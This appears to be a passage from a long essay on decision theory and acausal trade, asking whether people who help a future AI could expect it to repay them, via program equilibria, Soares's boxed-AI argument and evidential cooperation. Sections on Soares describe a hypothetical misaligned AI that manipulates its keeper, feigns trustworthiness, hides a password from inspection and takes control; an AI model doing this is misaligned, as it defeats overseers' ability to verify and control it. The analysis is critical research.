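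Only the first player in this equilibrium has to make a prediction. The second player just has to be predictable and respond to money it has actually received, which an AI with good historical records could do without reconstructing anybody's mind. The helper, as the first player, has the harder task, because the equilibrium depends on the helper being able to run the AI's program before handing over the $3.

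### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

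Two FairBots seem to face the same endless loop as two simulators, since each needs a proof about the other's search for a proof. They escape it through a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □P standing for "PA has a proof of P", Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. In other words, if PA can prove that P would be true if PA had a proof of it, then PA can prove P outright. This is surprising because □P → P seems like it should hold for every P, yet the theorem implies that PA can prove it only for statements PA can prove anyway.

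Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. PA can prove the line above, so by Löb's theorem PA proves "A and B".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

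Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, which doesn't depend on cooperation being the better outcome. Oesterheld explained to Filan that if two programs each defected upon finding a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, both would defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both self-consistent, and the programs reach whichever one they search for a proof of.

If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. An unlimited search for proofs would never finish, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Andrew Critch, 2016) shows that the result holds for programs that check only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues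 have since built the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot could defect without losing anything. Barasz and colleagues saw this as a weakness, so they designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

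PrudentBot runs its second test, whether the other agent defects against DefectBot, in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA alone is too weak to show that FairBot passes. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot rule this out because it cannot prove its own consistency.

The table shows the outcome of every pairing, with C for cooperate and D for defect. The first letter is the row program's action and the second is the column program's.

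| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

With the payoffs above, PrudentBot earns a total of 11 from meeting one program of each kind, FairBot earns 10, DefectBot 7 and CooperateBot 6. If people who help the AI resemble CooperateBot, as some critics hold, an AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would give them nothing, because their help is unconditional.

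Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot's defection against unconditional cooperators with a joke about the common cold. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. You could infect your friends as a favour in return, but nobody thinks you should, because the virus's behaviour doesn't depend on yours.

Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting CooperateBot is wise. An opponent might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that first checks how you treat CooperateBot. If you knew this, you would cooperate with both. By the same reasoning, an AI might reward even unconditional helpers if other people's help depended on how it treated the unconditional helpers.

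Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes, among others, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove against the simulating program, which either cooperates outright or copies what its opponent does in the simulation, so both cooperate.

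### What a person and a future AI would have

All these results assume readable code and enough computation to use it. They also require at least one side to base its action on what the other would do. In the prisoner's dilemma both sides must do this, because a player does better by defecting against someone who cooperates regardless. In the trust game, the helper decides whether to give based on the AI's program, while the AI only needs to respond to the gift.

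Nobody has written the future AI's program, so a person today cannot read its code. Oesterheld told Filan that even with another living person, we have at most a vague model of how their brain works, and cannot run it. Barasz and colleagues also deny that their theorems have direct implications for human beings, whose ability to read one another bears "only the slightest analogy" to the formal setting.

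Having the code might not be enough either. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament of such programs, analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. One could run the network instead, but nobody today has a computer that could run a superintelligence. The only requirement of the theorems that a person can still meet is to make their help conditional, by resolving not to help unless convinced that the AI would repay them.

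A future AI would be much better placed to bargain by prediction, because it would have vast computing power and could make its reward conditional on help. It would not have its helpers' source code, but it wouldn't need the code in a game like the trust game.

In a program game, both players fix their programs before either program reads the other. This condition is harder to meet with a future AI, because a helper who acts before the AI exists would have to predict which version of its program will be running when the reward is due.

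Duclaux and colleagues model the degrees of access between seeing all of an opponent's code and seeing none of it. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted. A "transparency map" τ_i determines which belief player i's program receives for each possible opponent. With full transparency, the belief always identifies the opponent's actual program. If the map is constant, the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, so player i is in effect just choosing an action. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium.

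Each player has a separate map, so the model can describe a very one-sided relationship. Suppose the AI knows the helper's program perfectly, while the helper's map is constant. Replacing the AI's program with DefectBot would then leave the helper's action unchanged and gain the AI a point whenever it would otherwise have cooperated. There is therefore no cooperative equilibrium, however well the AI understands the helper. Cooperation fails in the trust game for the same reason. If the first player sends the money whatever the second player's program is, the second player has no reason to return any of it.

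The helper's beliefs therefore have to depend on the AI's real program, but they do not have to be proofs. Filan treats the proof-based work as a model of agents who have good beliefs about each other. Filan hopes, but is not sure, that something like Löb's theorem also holds for such beliefs. Barasz and colleagues listed replacing proof with probability among their open problems.

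## The objection that people today can only guess what the AI will do

In a program game, cooperation collapses if one player's belief about the other doesn't depend on the program the other submits. Nate Soares argued in a 2022 essay that everyone alive today is in that player's position. Soares helped to develop functional decision theory, so he accepts that it can be rational to give a reward because somebody predicted it. He thinks people misread the theory when they expect agents who follow it to be friendly to everyone. Such an agent gives rewards when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and Soares doubts that a future AI will benefit from rewarding people who could only guess what it would do when they helped it.

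His example is an AI that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box. The person with the key hopes to trade its release for half the universe. Soares expects that in reality the AI would manipulate its keeper, or that some committee would release it because a competitor was close behind. But he argues that the trade fails even if the keeper can't be manipulated and decides alone.

1. The keeper studies the AI without fully understanding it. It looks like an agent that keeps bargains, so the keeper puts the chance of getting half the universe at 50 per cent. That is a quarter of the universe on average.
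2. The keeper expects less from the next AI that somebody builds, and opens the box.
3. The AI takes control and gathers resources. Before spending them, it looks back and asks whether the keeper would have acted differently if it had been going to keep everything.
4. It sees that the keeper was guessing. Many AIs that would break the bargain look the same to the keeper, who would have released any of them for the same reason.
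5. Breaking the bargain therefore costs the AI nothing and doubles its paperclips, so it keeps everything.

A helper today knows even less than this keeper, who at least has the AI's code to look at.

### How accurate the guess has to be

Soares doesn't demand near-perfect prediction. In Newcomb's problem, he notes, taking one box is the better choice if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. To derive this, let p be the chance that the predictor is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box yields $1,000,000 with probability p. Taking both yields a certain $1,000, plus $1,000,000 with probability 1 − p. One box is better when

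p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Moving the terms in p to the left gives (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000, so 2p − 1 must be more than 0.001 and p more than 0.5005. Here 2p − 1 is how much choosing one box raises the chance that the opaque box is full. It only has to exceed a thousandth because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the $1,000,000 prize.

The words "whichever choice the agent makes" are essential. Suppose nine people in ten take one box, and a predictor fills the box for everybody. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about everyone who takes both boxes, and they leave with $1,001,000. Nobody therefore has a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Similarly, somebody who trusts every future AI could be right just as often, and the AIs would have just as little reason to carry out their side of the trade.

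Soares also compares unconditional helpers to a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An LDT agent defects against the rock in a prisoner's dilemma, as PrudentBot does against a program that always cooperates. Like Oesterheld, he allows an exception if other opponents care how the agent treats rocks. Suppose the agent expects one opponent in ten to be a rock, while the other nine cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and rocks. With the payoffs used earlier (3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector), an agent that cooperates with everyone scores 3 points per game. An agent that defects against rocks scores 4 points against a rock and 1 against anyone else, or 1.3 on average. Defecting against rocks scores higher only if they make up more than two thirds of the opponents.

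Soares doubts that a real AI will meet many agents who would treat it worse for having exploited blind helpers. He weights agents by how much they can offer, and doubts that all the aliens an AI might ever meet would together offer as much as the half of the universe it would have to give up. His argument is much weaker when the AI owes a helper far less than half the universe.

### An AI that only looks trustworthy

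An AI that would keep its word has a strong incentive to show its keeper that it would. Soares points out that an AI has an even stronger incentive to seem honest while planning to cheat, since it then gets both its freedom and the whole universe. If nobody can interpret the numbers that make up its mind, a dishonest AI can make every argument for its release that an honest one could.

Being honest with some partners wouldn't stop an AI from cheating others. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that the keeper can't read, and cooperates with anyone who finds it. An alien superintelligence could read that part and find the password. The keeper would see a mostly familiar mind with a few unclear parts, and the AI would cheat the keeper. An AI built this way could exploit people without losing its more capable trading partners.

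Soares then argues that anyone who could verify such a bargain wouldn't need it. The keeper has to confirm that the AI will keep its side of the bargain if released, that no hidden part of its mind will prevent this, and that what it plans to deliver is what people want. Someone who could check all that could check a simpler promise, to do good unconditionally. The keeper could refuse to release the AI until it had written the code for a second AI, one that would verifiably use 0.1 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what humanity would want. The first AI would do the difficult design work, and the keeper would only have to check it. If the first AI refused, the keeper could store it and try a different one.

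One reader of the essay doubted that last step. Suppose the keeper might produce any of a hundred AIs with different goals, all equally likely, and offers each of them a single star. An AI that thinks only about its own case accepts, because otherwise it gets nothing. But if all hundred have a policy of refusing anything less than half the universe, the keeper gets a hundred refusals and may give in. Each AI would then start with a 1 per cent chance of half the universe instead of a single star. The reader's point affects how much the keeper must offer, but not the argument about verification.

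That argument is strongest for people who decide what gets built. Someone who donates to another group's project might be able to check an AI's promise but have no say in its design, so a bargain could be their best option. This makes little difference for now, since nobody can yet check such promises.

### Leake's case for partial confidence

According to Wei Dai, Yudkowsky is partly responsible for the optimism that Soares attacks. In an online argument about fifteen years earlier, Yudkowsky had told Dai that smart players would cooperate even in rounds that nobody could observe, because weaker players would otherwise foresee the defection. Dai thought this implied that, if nobody can align a superintelligence, people should build an unaligned one and expect it to treat them well. Yudkowsky replied that his "dumb" players could still simulate others faithfully, which people can't do. Dai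 pointed to old comments that seemed to be about a human player, Dai. But in one of them, Yudkowsky had already warned that a person who miscalculates what such an agent will do loses out, because the person's action then doesn't depend on the agent's.

Another participant said that building a superintelligence isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since humanity can't make its choice conditional on what the AI will do. Dai objected that the original puzzle was designed so that the prisoners couldn't do this either. But they agreed that predicting the AI's behavior would be difficult in practice. The other participant expected an AI to be keen to trade if people could reliably predict whether it would reward them, and Dai thought Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about such predictions.

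Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of agents, is more hopeful. Leake prefers to help by slowing down AI progress. A team that aligns a superintelligence will have succeeded partly because it had enough time, so Leake expects the team to give the people who slowed progress a share in deciding what the AI pursues. On this view, LDT agents reliably reward people who helped them, even if the agents couldn't observe the help when it was given, because such agents win more often.

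A critic answered that LDT doesn't oblige anyone to return a favour. LDT agents behave like PrudentBot, which exploits unconditional cooperators, so a helper can earn a reward only if the help depends on what the AI will really do. Learning that would require analysing the AI's code far beyond anyone's present ability. Leake can help whoever ends up in control, the critic said, but that help won't depend on whether the winner returns the favour.

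Leake made two replies. The first was that a helper doesn't need certainty, or even to know who will win. The helper only needs some confidence that the winner will repay the help, and can weigh the expected reward accordingly. The second was that some people can be trusted to repay. Leake said Yudkowsky would surely pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker even if he placed no value on returning favours. The critic thought that people who repaid would do so because they valued reciprocity. Leake asked whether, in that case, everyone who doesn't value reciprocity for its own sake must be left in the desert.

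Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* partly supports the first reply. People usually have only probabilistic knowledge of how others decide, so they cooperate much less easily than programs that can read each other's code. Under LDT, they should still weigh that knowledge by its strength. But Leake's confidence is different from the dependence that the critic asks for. If a helper is 60 per cent sure that the AI will reward them, but would be just as sure if it were going to cheat, the AI has no reason to reward them. It might have a reason if the helper is only 2 per cent sure, but would have been 1 per cent sure if it were going to cheat.

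The second reply is stronger, because Yudkowsky already exists and has argued in public for many years that one should pay the driver. If he were the sort of person who would keep the money once in town, he would probably have written something different, and Leake would have judged him differently. Leake's judgement therefore depends on what Yudkowsky is like, much as the driver's judgement depends on what he sees in the traveller's face. The dependence is weaker in Leake's case, since a cheat could write the same essays and power might change an honest person.

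It also weakens when the helper supports many possible winners at once. Suppose twenty teams are equally likely to succeed and a helper gives them all more time. If the helper knew that one of the twenty would cheat, the expected reward would fall by only 5 per cent, which would change very few helpers' minds. Each team could therefore cheat and lose little help. Leake's best example is also a human whose character others can judge, whereas an unaligned AI has no such record before it exists.

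### Large payments and small ones

The repayment condition shows how strongly a person's choice to help must depend on whether the AI repays, for a given payment. It compares q1, the chance that a person helps an AI that repays, with q0, the chance that they help one that doesn't. If the AI gives up a share s of its gain, repaying is the better policy when q1 > q0/(1 − s).

| Share of its gain the AI gives up | q1 must be more than | Of a million people who help a repaying AI, how many must be helping only because it repays |
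|---|---|---|
| A half | 2 × q0 | More than 500,000 |
| A tenth | 1.11 × q0 | More than 100,000 |
| A thousandth | 1.001 × q0 | More than 1,000 |
| A millionth | 1.000001 × q0 | More than 1 |

Soares's keeper asks for half, so an AI would do better by being honest only if honest AIs were more than twice as likely to get out as dishonest ones. If keepers released honest AIs 80 per cent of the time, they would have to release dishonest ones less than 40 per cent of the time. If they asked for a thousandth instead, that limit would rise to 79.92 per cent.

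Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts Soares's argument when it concerns large shares of the AI's resources, but not tiny ones. He thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend at least a tiny fraction, perhaps between a millionth and a trillionth, on what people now alive want. He objects that Soares shifts partway through the essay to arguing about half of the universe.

Soares did consider trades in which the AI gives up very little. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so an AI should give one up unless it is almost certain that the keeper's choice didn't depend on the AI's. He thinks it could be that certain, because getting the probability down to 10⁻²⁴ takes only about as much evidence as 80 fair coin tosses provide, and a superintelligence could devote a star's worth of resources to studying how people think. If the keeper had looked in the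 wrong place or missed the password, the AI could see that in the records or in a scan of the keeper's brain.

He also warns against measuring the wrong kind of dependence. The question for an unaligned AI is whether people could tell from its own code if it would keep its side of the deal or cheat, and whether they acted on what they found. People shown the code of many possible AIs would probably approve of aligned ones more often than unaligned ones, but that difference between AIs doesn't give any one of them a reason to keep its side of the deal.

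A helper today doesn't have the AI's code and must rely on its general features. Suppose Maria gives money to an AI project because she expects the AI to be highly intelligent, to have learned from human writing and to understand decision theory. An AI that was going to cheat her would have all three features too, so she would still give the money. Here q1 and q0 are exactly equal, and the condition fails however little the AI would have to give up to reward her. If it had to give up very little, a weak dependence of her choice on the AI's would be enough, but there would still have to be some.

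The AI may be unsure whether Maria's choice depended on its own, and that uncertainty can be enough to justify a small reward. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance that she somehow detected its real character, so that she would have been half as likely to help a cheat, and a 99 per cent chance that she detected nothing. With q1 at 0.3 in both cases, q0 averages 0.2985, which is half a per cent below q1. That difference justifies a reward for which the AI gives up a thousandth of what her help was worth, but not one for which it gives up a hundredth. However, the AI has every reason to check its records before rewarding her, and doing so might soon reduce the 1 per cent to almost nothing.

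How much dependence an AI sees may also vary with its design. One of Soares's readers suggested that some AIs would see their choices as linked to those of anyone who reasons even vaguely as they do, while others would see a link only to near-exact copies of themselves. The reader thought either kind of AI could keep its view after reflecting on itself, just as AIs with different starting beliefs could. An AI of the first kind would see some dependence between its choice and almost any helper's. But repayment requires a link that favors repaying, and the reader compared this link's effect to shuffling a deck that is already random, because it could as easily make cheating look useful.

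Better evidence might come from AIs that already exist. If the future AI descends from models that people can test now, the same training could shape both the test results and the AI's later behaviour. People would then be less willing to help if the models they tested often cheated. This link would be weak, because the tests so far have hardly covered whether models reward past help, and the AI may have changed greatly by the time it can reward anyone. The helper's and the AI's decisions could also be linked if the two reason alike, since they may then reach the same conclusion without either modelling the other in detail. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds.

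### What a picture of the AI would have to get right

Some accounts of acausal trade avoid guesswork by giving both sides perfect simulations. The blogger Scott Alexander published one, half in jest, on 1 April 2018. It begins with two players in separate rooms, each with a supercomputer that simulates the other's brain. Each can negotiate with the simulated opponent, knowing that the same negotiation is happening in the other room with the same result. Alexander then imagines superintelligences doing this across universes that can't affect one another. They all agree to pursue an average of their values, which in effect makes them a single godlike entity. Mortals can become provisional members of a sort. Someone who does the entity's will might be rewarded after death by a superintelligence in another universe, which would continue a simulated copy of them.

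Curtis Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argued that the scheme fails whether the simulations are perfect or not. Heinen reasoned that a perfect simulation of a universe would be indistinguishable from a real universe, and so would be real. Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate. An AI therefore couldn't observe its own simulation, which it would need to do to trade.

This half of the critique is weak. An AI that reads its own computer's memory sends nothing to the universe it is simulating, so it breaks no rule against communication between the two. Heinen adds that the AI's observations would change its behaviour. The simulated AI would have to include that change, which would depend on a further simulation, and so on. Program games face the same regress, and theorists have found several ways to end it, such as having each program occasionally cooperate without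 checking the other.

Heinen's argument about imperfect simulations is more relevant to people. A small error at the start grows over time, until the simulation no longer matches what it represents. An AI that can't observe the other universe would never detect the mismatch. A simulation is also limited by the machine it runs on, so a simpler mind can't accurately simulate a more complex one. Heinen concluded that the AIs would need to agree on a limit to their complexity. But they could agree on it only through acausal trade, which couldn't work until the limit was in place.

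Trade, though, requires only a good enough prediction of whether the other side will keep its side of the deal, not a match in every detail. A participant in a forum discussion of acausal trade illustrated this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go. Somebody who knows how AlphaZero was trained can be sure, without simulating a single move, that it would never take a bribe to lose, because it chooses its moves only to win the current game. Another participant replied that nobody has yet built an advanced agent with known goals and a robust design, so it is unclear whether this kind of knowledge will ever be available for the agents that matter. The same participant thought that a human facing a vastly superior mind would be more open to manipulation than to trade.

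To reach a good enough answer, a helper still has to judge four things that nobody knows: which decision theory the AI will follow when it takes control, whether it will keep that theory when it rewrites itself, whether it will still give weight to ways history might have gone, and how much it will think a stranger's gift depended on its own decision. If the helper had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all four would be about 66 per cent.

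The helper would also have to know what the AI would hand over. Soares imagines asking the paperclip AI for diamonds and finding that the English word leaves far too much undefined for a mind that doesn't think in English. One reader objected that a superintelligence will know what people meant, probably better than they do. That may be true, but it gives the helper no assurance that the AI will deliver what people meant.

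Ordinary predictions improve because people find out when they are wrong. A driver who rescues many travellers learns which faces to trust, and a forecaster sees the next day's weather. No singleton has ever paid a helper or refused to, so nobody has been able to correct a mistaken prediction about one. Like Heinen's AIs, a helper could be badly wrong without noticing. The AI could discover the error by reading the records, but this would only confirm that it had no reason to pay. Yudkowsky made a related point in his reply to Roko's post about a punishing AI, saying that people lack the knowledge such a deal would require.

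### A successor that would make the same offer

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano explored a case in which the side that has to trust first can examine the other side before doing so. He asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

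Christiano gives an example that he calls implausible. People simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own, then show its members the real world and give it to them. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own world and receive another inside someone else's simulation. Christiano thought this would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

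Selfish civilizations would spoil the trade by accepting new worlds while keeping their own. So the simulators test each civilization first, and release it only if its members would make the same offer to a civilization they had simulated. Unlike Soares's keeper, the simulators therefore base their decision on what the other side would do. A civilization that would refuse to make the offer stays in the simulation and so loses the world it would have been given. If only one in ten would make the offer, the simulators have to create about ten to find one, which takes ten times the resources.

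Christiano thinks that even a follower of causal decision theory has a reason to join in, because we might be the ones under test rather than the simulators. In that case, making the offer would get us out. He notes that this depends on how accurately the simulators can judge people's intentions, and on whether a civilization could look cooperative throughout the test and cheat afterwards.

A reader questioned whether the simulations could be accurate enough. To learn whether a civilization would make the offer, the simulators have to know how it would treat a civilization that it simulated itself, which would have to judge yet another. An exact simulation uses less computing power than the world that runs it, so exact tests could hand control only to smaller and smaller civilizations. The simulators would have to judge larger ones from incomplete simulations, which the reader thought might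 be as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano was more optimistic because he thought the simulators could fake the results of the inner simulation and watch how people reacted, which should take little more computing power than simulating those people. They could also rerun the same decision under many conditions and ask some of the simulated people to explain how their society makes such choices.

If Christiano is right, his example is an exception to Soares's claim that anyone able to verify a bargain could build an aligned AI instead. The simulators would learn what a civilization does by watching it, without knowing how to design a mind that shares their values. Christiano called the method hopelessly impractical and would still much prefer an aligned AI, which would leave people free to change their minds later. The test also relies on the simulated people being, as he put it, "no smarter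 than we are" when they make their choice, but a helper today would have to run it on a superintelligence.

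## Correlated decisions and shared norms as substitutes for prediction

A helper who cannot predict a future AI may still hope to cooperate with it. Psychological twins can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma without simulating each other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) extends this idea to strangers in parts of the universe we can never reach. It is the view that we should benefit those whose decisions correlate with ours, since doing so is evidence that they do the same. Caspar Oesterheld introduced it in the 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

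### From a twin to a stranger

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives the other 3 points or keeps 1. Let P(C|C) be the chance that the other player cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) the chance that they cooperate if you defect. An EDT agent expects 3 × P(C|C) points from cooperating and 1 + 3 × P(C|D) from defecting, so it cooperates when

P(C|C) − P(C|D) > 1/3.

The difference is 1 for an exact copy. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred (2024) consider less exact copies in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. A copy that differs from you only in the colour of its shoes will almost certainly still decide as you do. The difference shrinks as the players diverge in ways that affect their reasoning, and once it falls below a third, the favour is no longer worth doing. To apply this test, you need only an estimate of how strongly the two choices correlate, not a detailed model of the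 other player.

Functional decision theory may not support the step from copies to near-copies. Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* (2024) points out that the theory has no clear formalization, so it is unclear how the theory applies to players who are merely similar.

A stranger on another planet would probably fall far short of a third. Oesterheld's answer is that weak correlations can add up if there are enough strangers. Several theories in cosmology imply a universe vastly larger than the part we can see, perhaps infinite, which would contain enormous numbers of agents facing choices like ours.

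Nguyen and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents. Each can take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. You and 9,999 others share the same values. Your choice raises by 0.002 the chance that each of those others makes the same choice, and by 0.001 the chance that each of the 990,000 agents with different values does.

| Money for your values from | If you take $1 | If you share $3 |
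|---|---|---|
| Your own choice | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| About 20 others with your values who choose likewise | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| 990 agents with different values who choose likewise | $0.00 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing costs you 97 cents directly but still comes out more than $9 ahead. Almost all the benefit comes from agents with different values. In this example, your correlation with them is 50 per cent of your correlation with agents who share your values, and sharing is better as long as that figure is above about 34 per cent. The absolute size of the correlations hardly matters in a big enough population. If both were a hundred times weaker, a population a hundred times larger would give the same totals.

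Someone who has a small chance of being correlated with each of a great many agents is almost certainly correlated with some of them, if those chances are independent. The argument then doesn't depend on a tiny chance of a huge payoff. Oesterheld compares this to a box of a million balls. If each ball independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue balls. The comparison fails if the person is correlated with either all of the agents or none of them.

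In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. Nguyen and Aldred describe three similar agents, no two of which can help each other. Each can still reason that if it gives, the agent that can help it probably gives too. Unlike most acausal trade, ECL doesn't make help conditional on getting something back from a particular partner, so no agent has to check whether a partner helped in return.

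It also offers a different kind of benefit, because agents we can never reach cannot send anyone a reward. They can only promote, where they are, things we care about wherever they happen, such as happiness or the absence of suffering, so someone who helps an AI in the hope of a long and comfortable life gets nothing from them.

### What a compromise would contain

The million agents have only two options, one of them obviously cooperative. Real agents would have to decide how much to give and to whom, without discussing it. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem among players in separate universes. Each player has a type, which combines its values with its circumstances, and all players start from the same beliefs about how common each type is. Treutlein also assumes that the players' contributions to any set of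 values add up, which suits someone who cares about total happiness but not someone who cares about the average.

The expected value of the outcome for a player of type t is then

EU_t = u_t,t + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′|t) × u_t′,t.

Here n is the number of players, p(t′|t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to another player being of type t′, and u_t′,t is what a player of type t′ produces for t's values. The sum runs over all types, including t. When n is large, the first term, which is the player's own contribution, is negligible.

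Suppose there are only two types, and let p be the chance that another player is of the other type. If the compromise makes each player of that type produce g more for your values, and makes each player of your own type produce l less, it benefits you when

p × g > (1 − p) × l.

With g = 3 and l = 1, p must be more than a quarter. Treutlein argues that p can include doubts about whether the others reason similarly enough, so a weak correlation with agents who have different values reduces the gains just as a shortage of such agents would.

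The gains can shrink quickly. Suppose the value of resources grows with the square root of their amount, and the two types mirror each other. If every player gives a share x of its resources to the other type's goals, each type gets (1 − p)√(1 − x) + p√x on average, which is highest at x = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance that another player is of the other type | Best share to give | Gain compared with giving nothing |
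|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Halving the chance from 1/2 to 1/4 cuts the gain by almost nine tenths. Players expect to meet fewer of the others, so each also gives them less. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because the first resources given to a neglected goal then matter far more than later ones.

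Treutlein doubts that agents should add up everyone's values after putting them on a common scale, because some agents could end up worse off than with no compromise. A better candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without a deal. But ECL involves no negotiations that could break down, so it is unclear what each player would get without one. A group of players might also do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

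Treutlein proves a folk theorem for this setting. It uses dependency equilibria, in which each player's action is best given what that action indicates about the others. Any outcome that leaves some players better off than in the uncooperative equilibrium, and none worse off, is a dependency equilibrium. Like Tennenholtz's theorem about programs, the result shows that many deals are possible but not which one the players would reach.

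### How much an unaligned AI's values should count

Lukas Finnveden, who has studied what ECL implies in practice, estimated how far it should make people care about others' values. Finnveden (2023), in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, begins with f, the average overlap between our values and those of another civilization. Without ECL, a benefit to a random civilization is worth f times as much as an equal benefit to our own values. Let r be our correlation with civilizations that don't share our values, divided by our correlation with those that do. From Finnveden's definitions, the weight under ECL works out as

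f + (1 − f) × r.

Finnveden guessed that f is about 18 per cent and r about a third. With those values, the weight rises roughly two and a half times, from 0.18 to about 0.45. Finnveden called these inputs terrible and expected that, with more thought, the estimated increase would be between 1.5 and 10 times.

The estimate covers only civilizations whose values come from an evolved species. Finnveden thought adding civilizations run by unaligned AIs would change it little. These probably don't greatly outnumber the civilizations already counted, and the case for cooperating with them is weaker because their minds and the decisions they face differ more from ours. In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden is unsure whether ECL gives people any reason to care about the values of unaligned AIs, and would be surprised if those values deserved more than half the weight of our own. Preventing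 an AI takeover would therefore remain at least about half as valuable as it seemed before considering ECL.

Finnveden gives half as an upper limit, and it applies only to what distant AIs care about beyond their own surroundings. If many of them valued a certain kind of artwork, ECL might give people a reason to be glad that an AI on Earth made it. But distant agents would have no reason to care whether people had helped an AI on Earth whose goal hardly anyone else shared.

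More powerful agents also tend to be less similar to us. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that unaligned superintelligences may be the agents most able to benefit us but also the ones we correlate with least. Near-copies of ourselves correlate with us strongly, but they have less power, and most of what they would do anyway is good by our standards.

### A singleton on Earth

The AI in the proposed bargain is harder to trade with than any of these partners, because it can find out what people did. Suppose Ana donates to an AI project, and decades later the AI reads the record of her donation. If it follows EDT, it then has no reason to reward her, because, as Finnveden observes, agents that follow EDT can influence only what they have not yet learned. Ana can foresee this when she decides, so her donation is not evidence that a fully informed AI will reward her, though it may be evidence that people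 in her position elsewhere also donate.

Two distant agents avoid this problem because neither ever sees what the other did. A commenter on *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, the LessWrong copy of Nguyen and Aldred's FAQ, suggested that learning about a partner helps in ordinary acausal trade but hurts in ECL, but could not say exactly why. An AI that reasoned updatelessly could still treat Ana's choice as open, and Nguyen and Aldred think updatelessness might help with partners who know too much. But the case for ECL would then depend on whether agents should reason updatelessly, which is disputed.

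Weak correlations with a million partners add up to a reliable gain, but Ana has only one potential partner, because there is only one singleton on Earth. If donating raises her chance of a reward by 0.001, the reward has to be worth more than a thousand times the donation for the donation to be worthwhile, and in all likelihood donating will make no difference to whether she gets it. Nguyen and Aldred's defence against the charge of betting on tiny chances doesn't apply to her, because it requires many partners whose correlations with us are at least partly independent.

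The two decisions are also very different. Ana chooses whether to risk her savings on something she barely understands, while the AI chooses whether to give something in return for what it already has. Nguyen and Aldred address such mismatches by describing the choice more abstractly, as whether to commit to benefiting the values of others who do ECL. A person and an AI could both face that choice. But the commitment is to the combined values of everyone who does ECL, with no special treatment for the people who helped build the AI.

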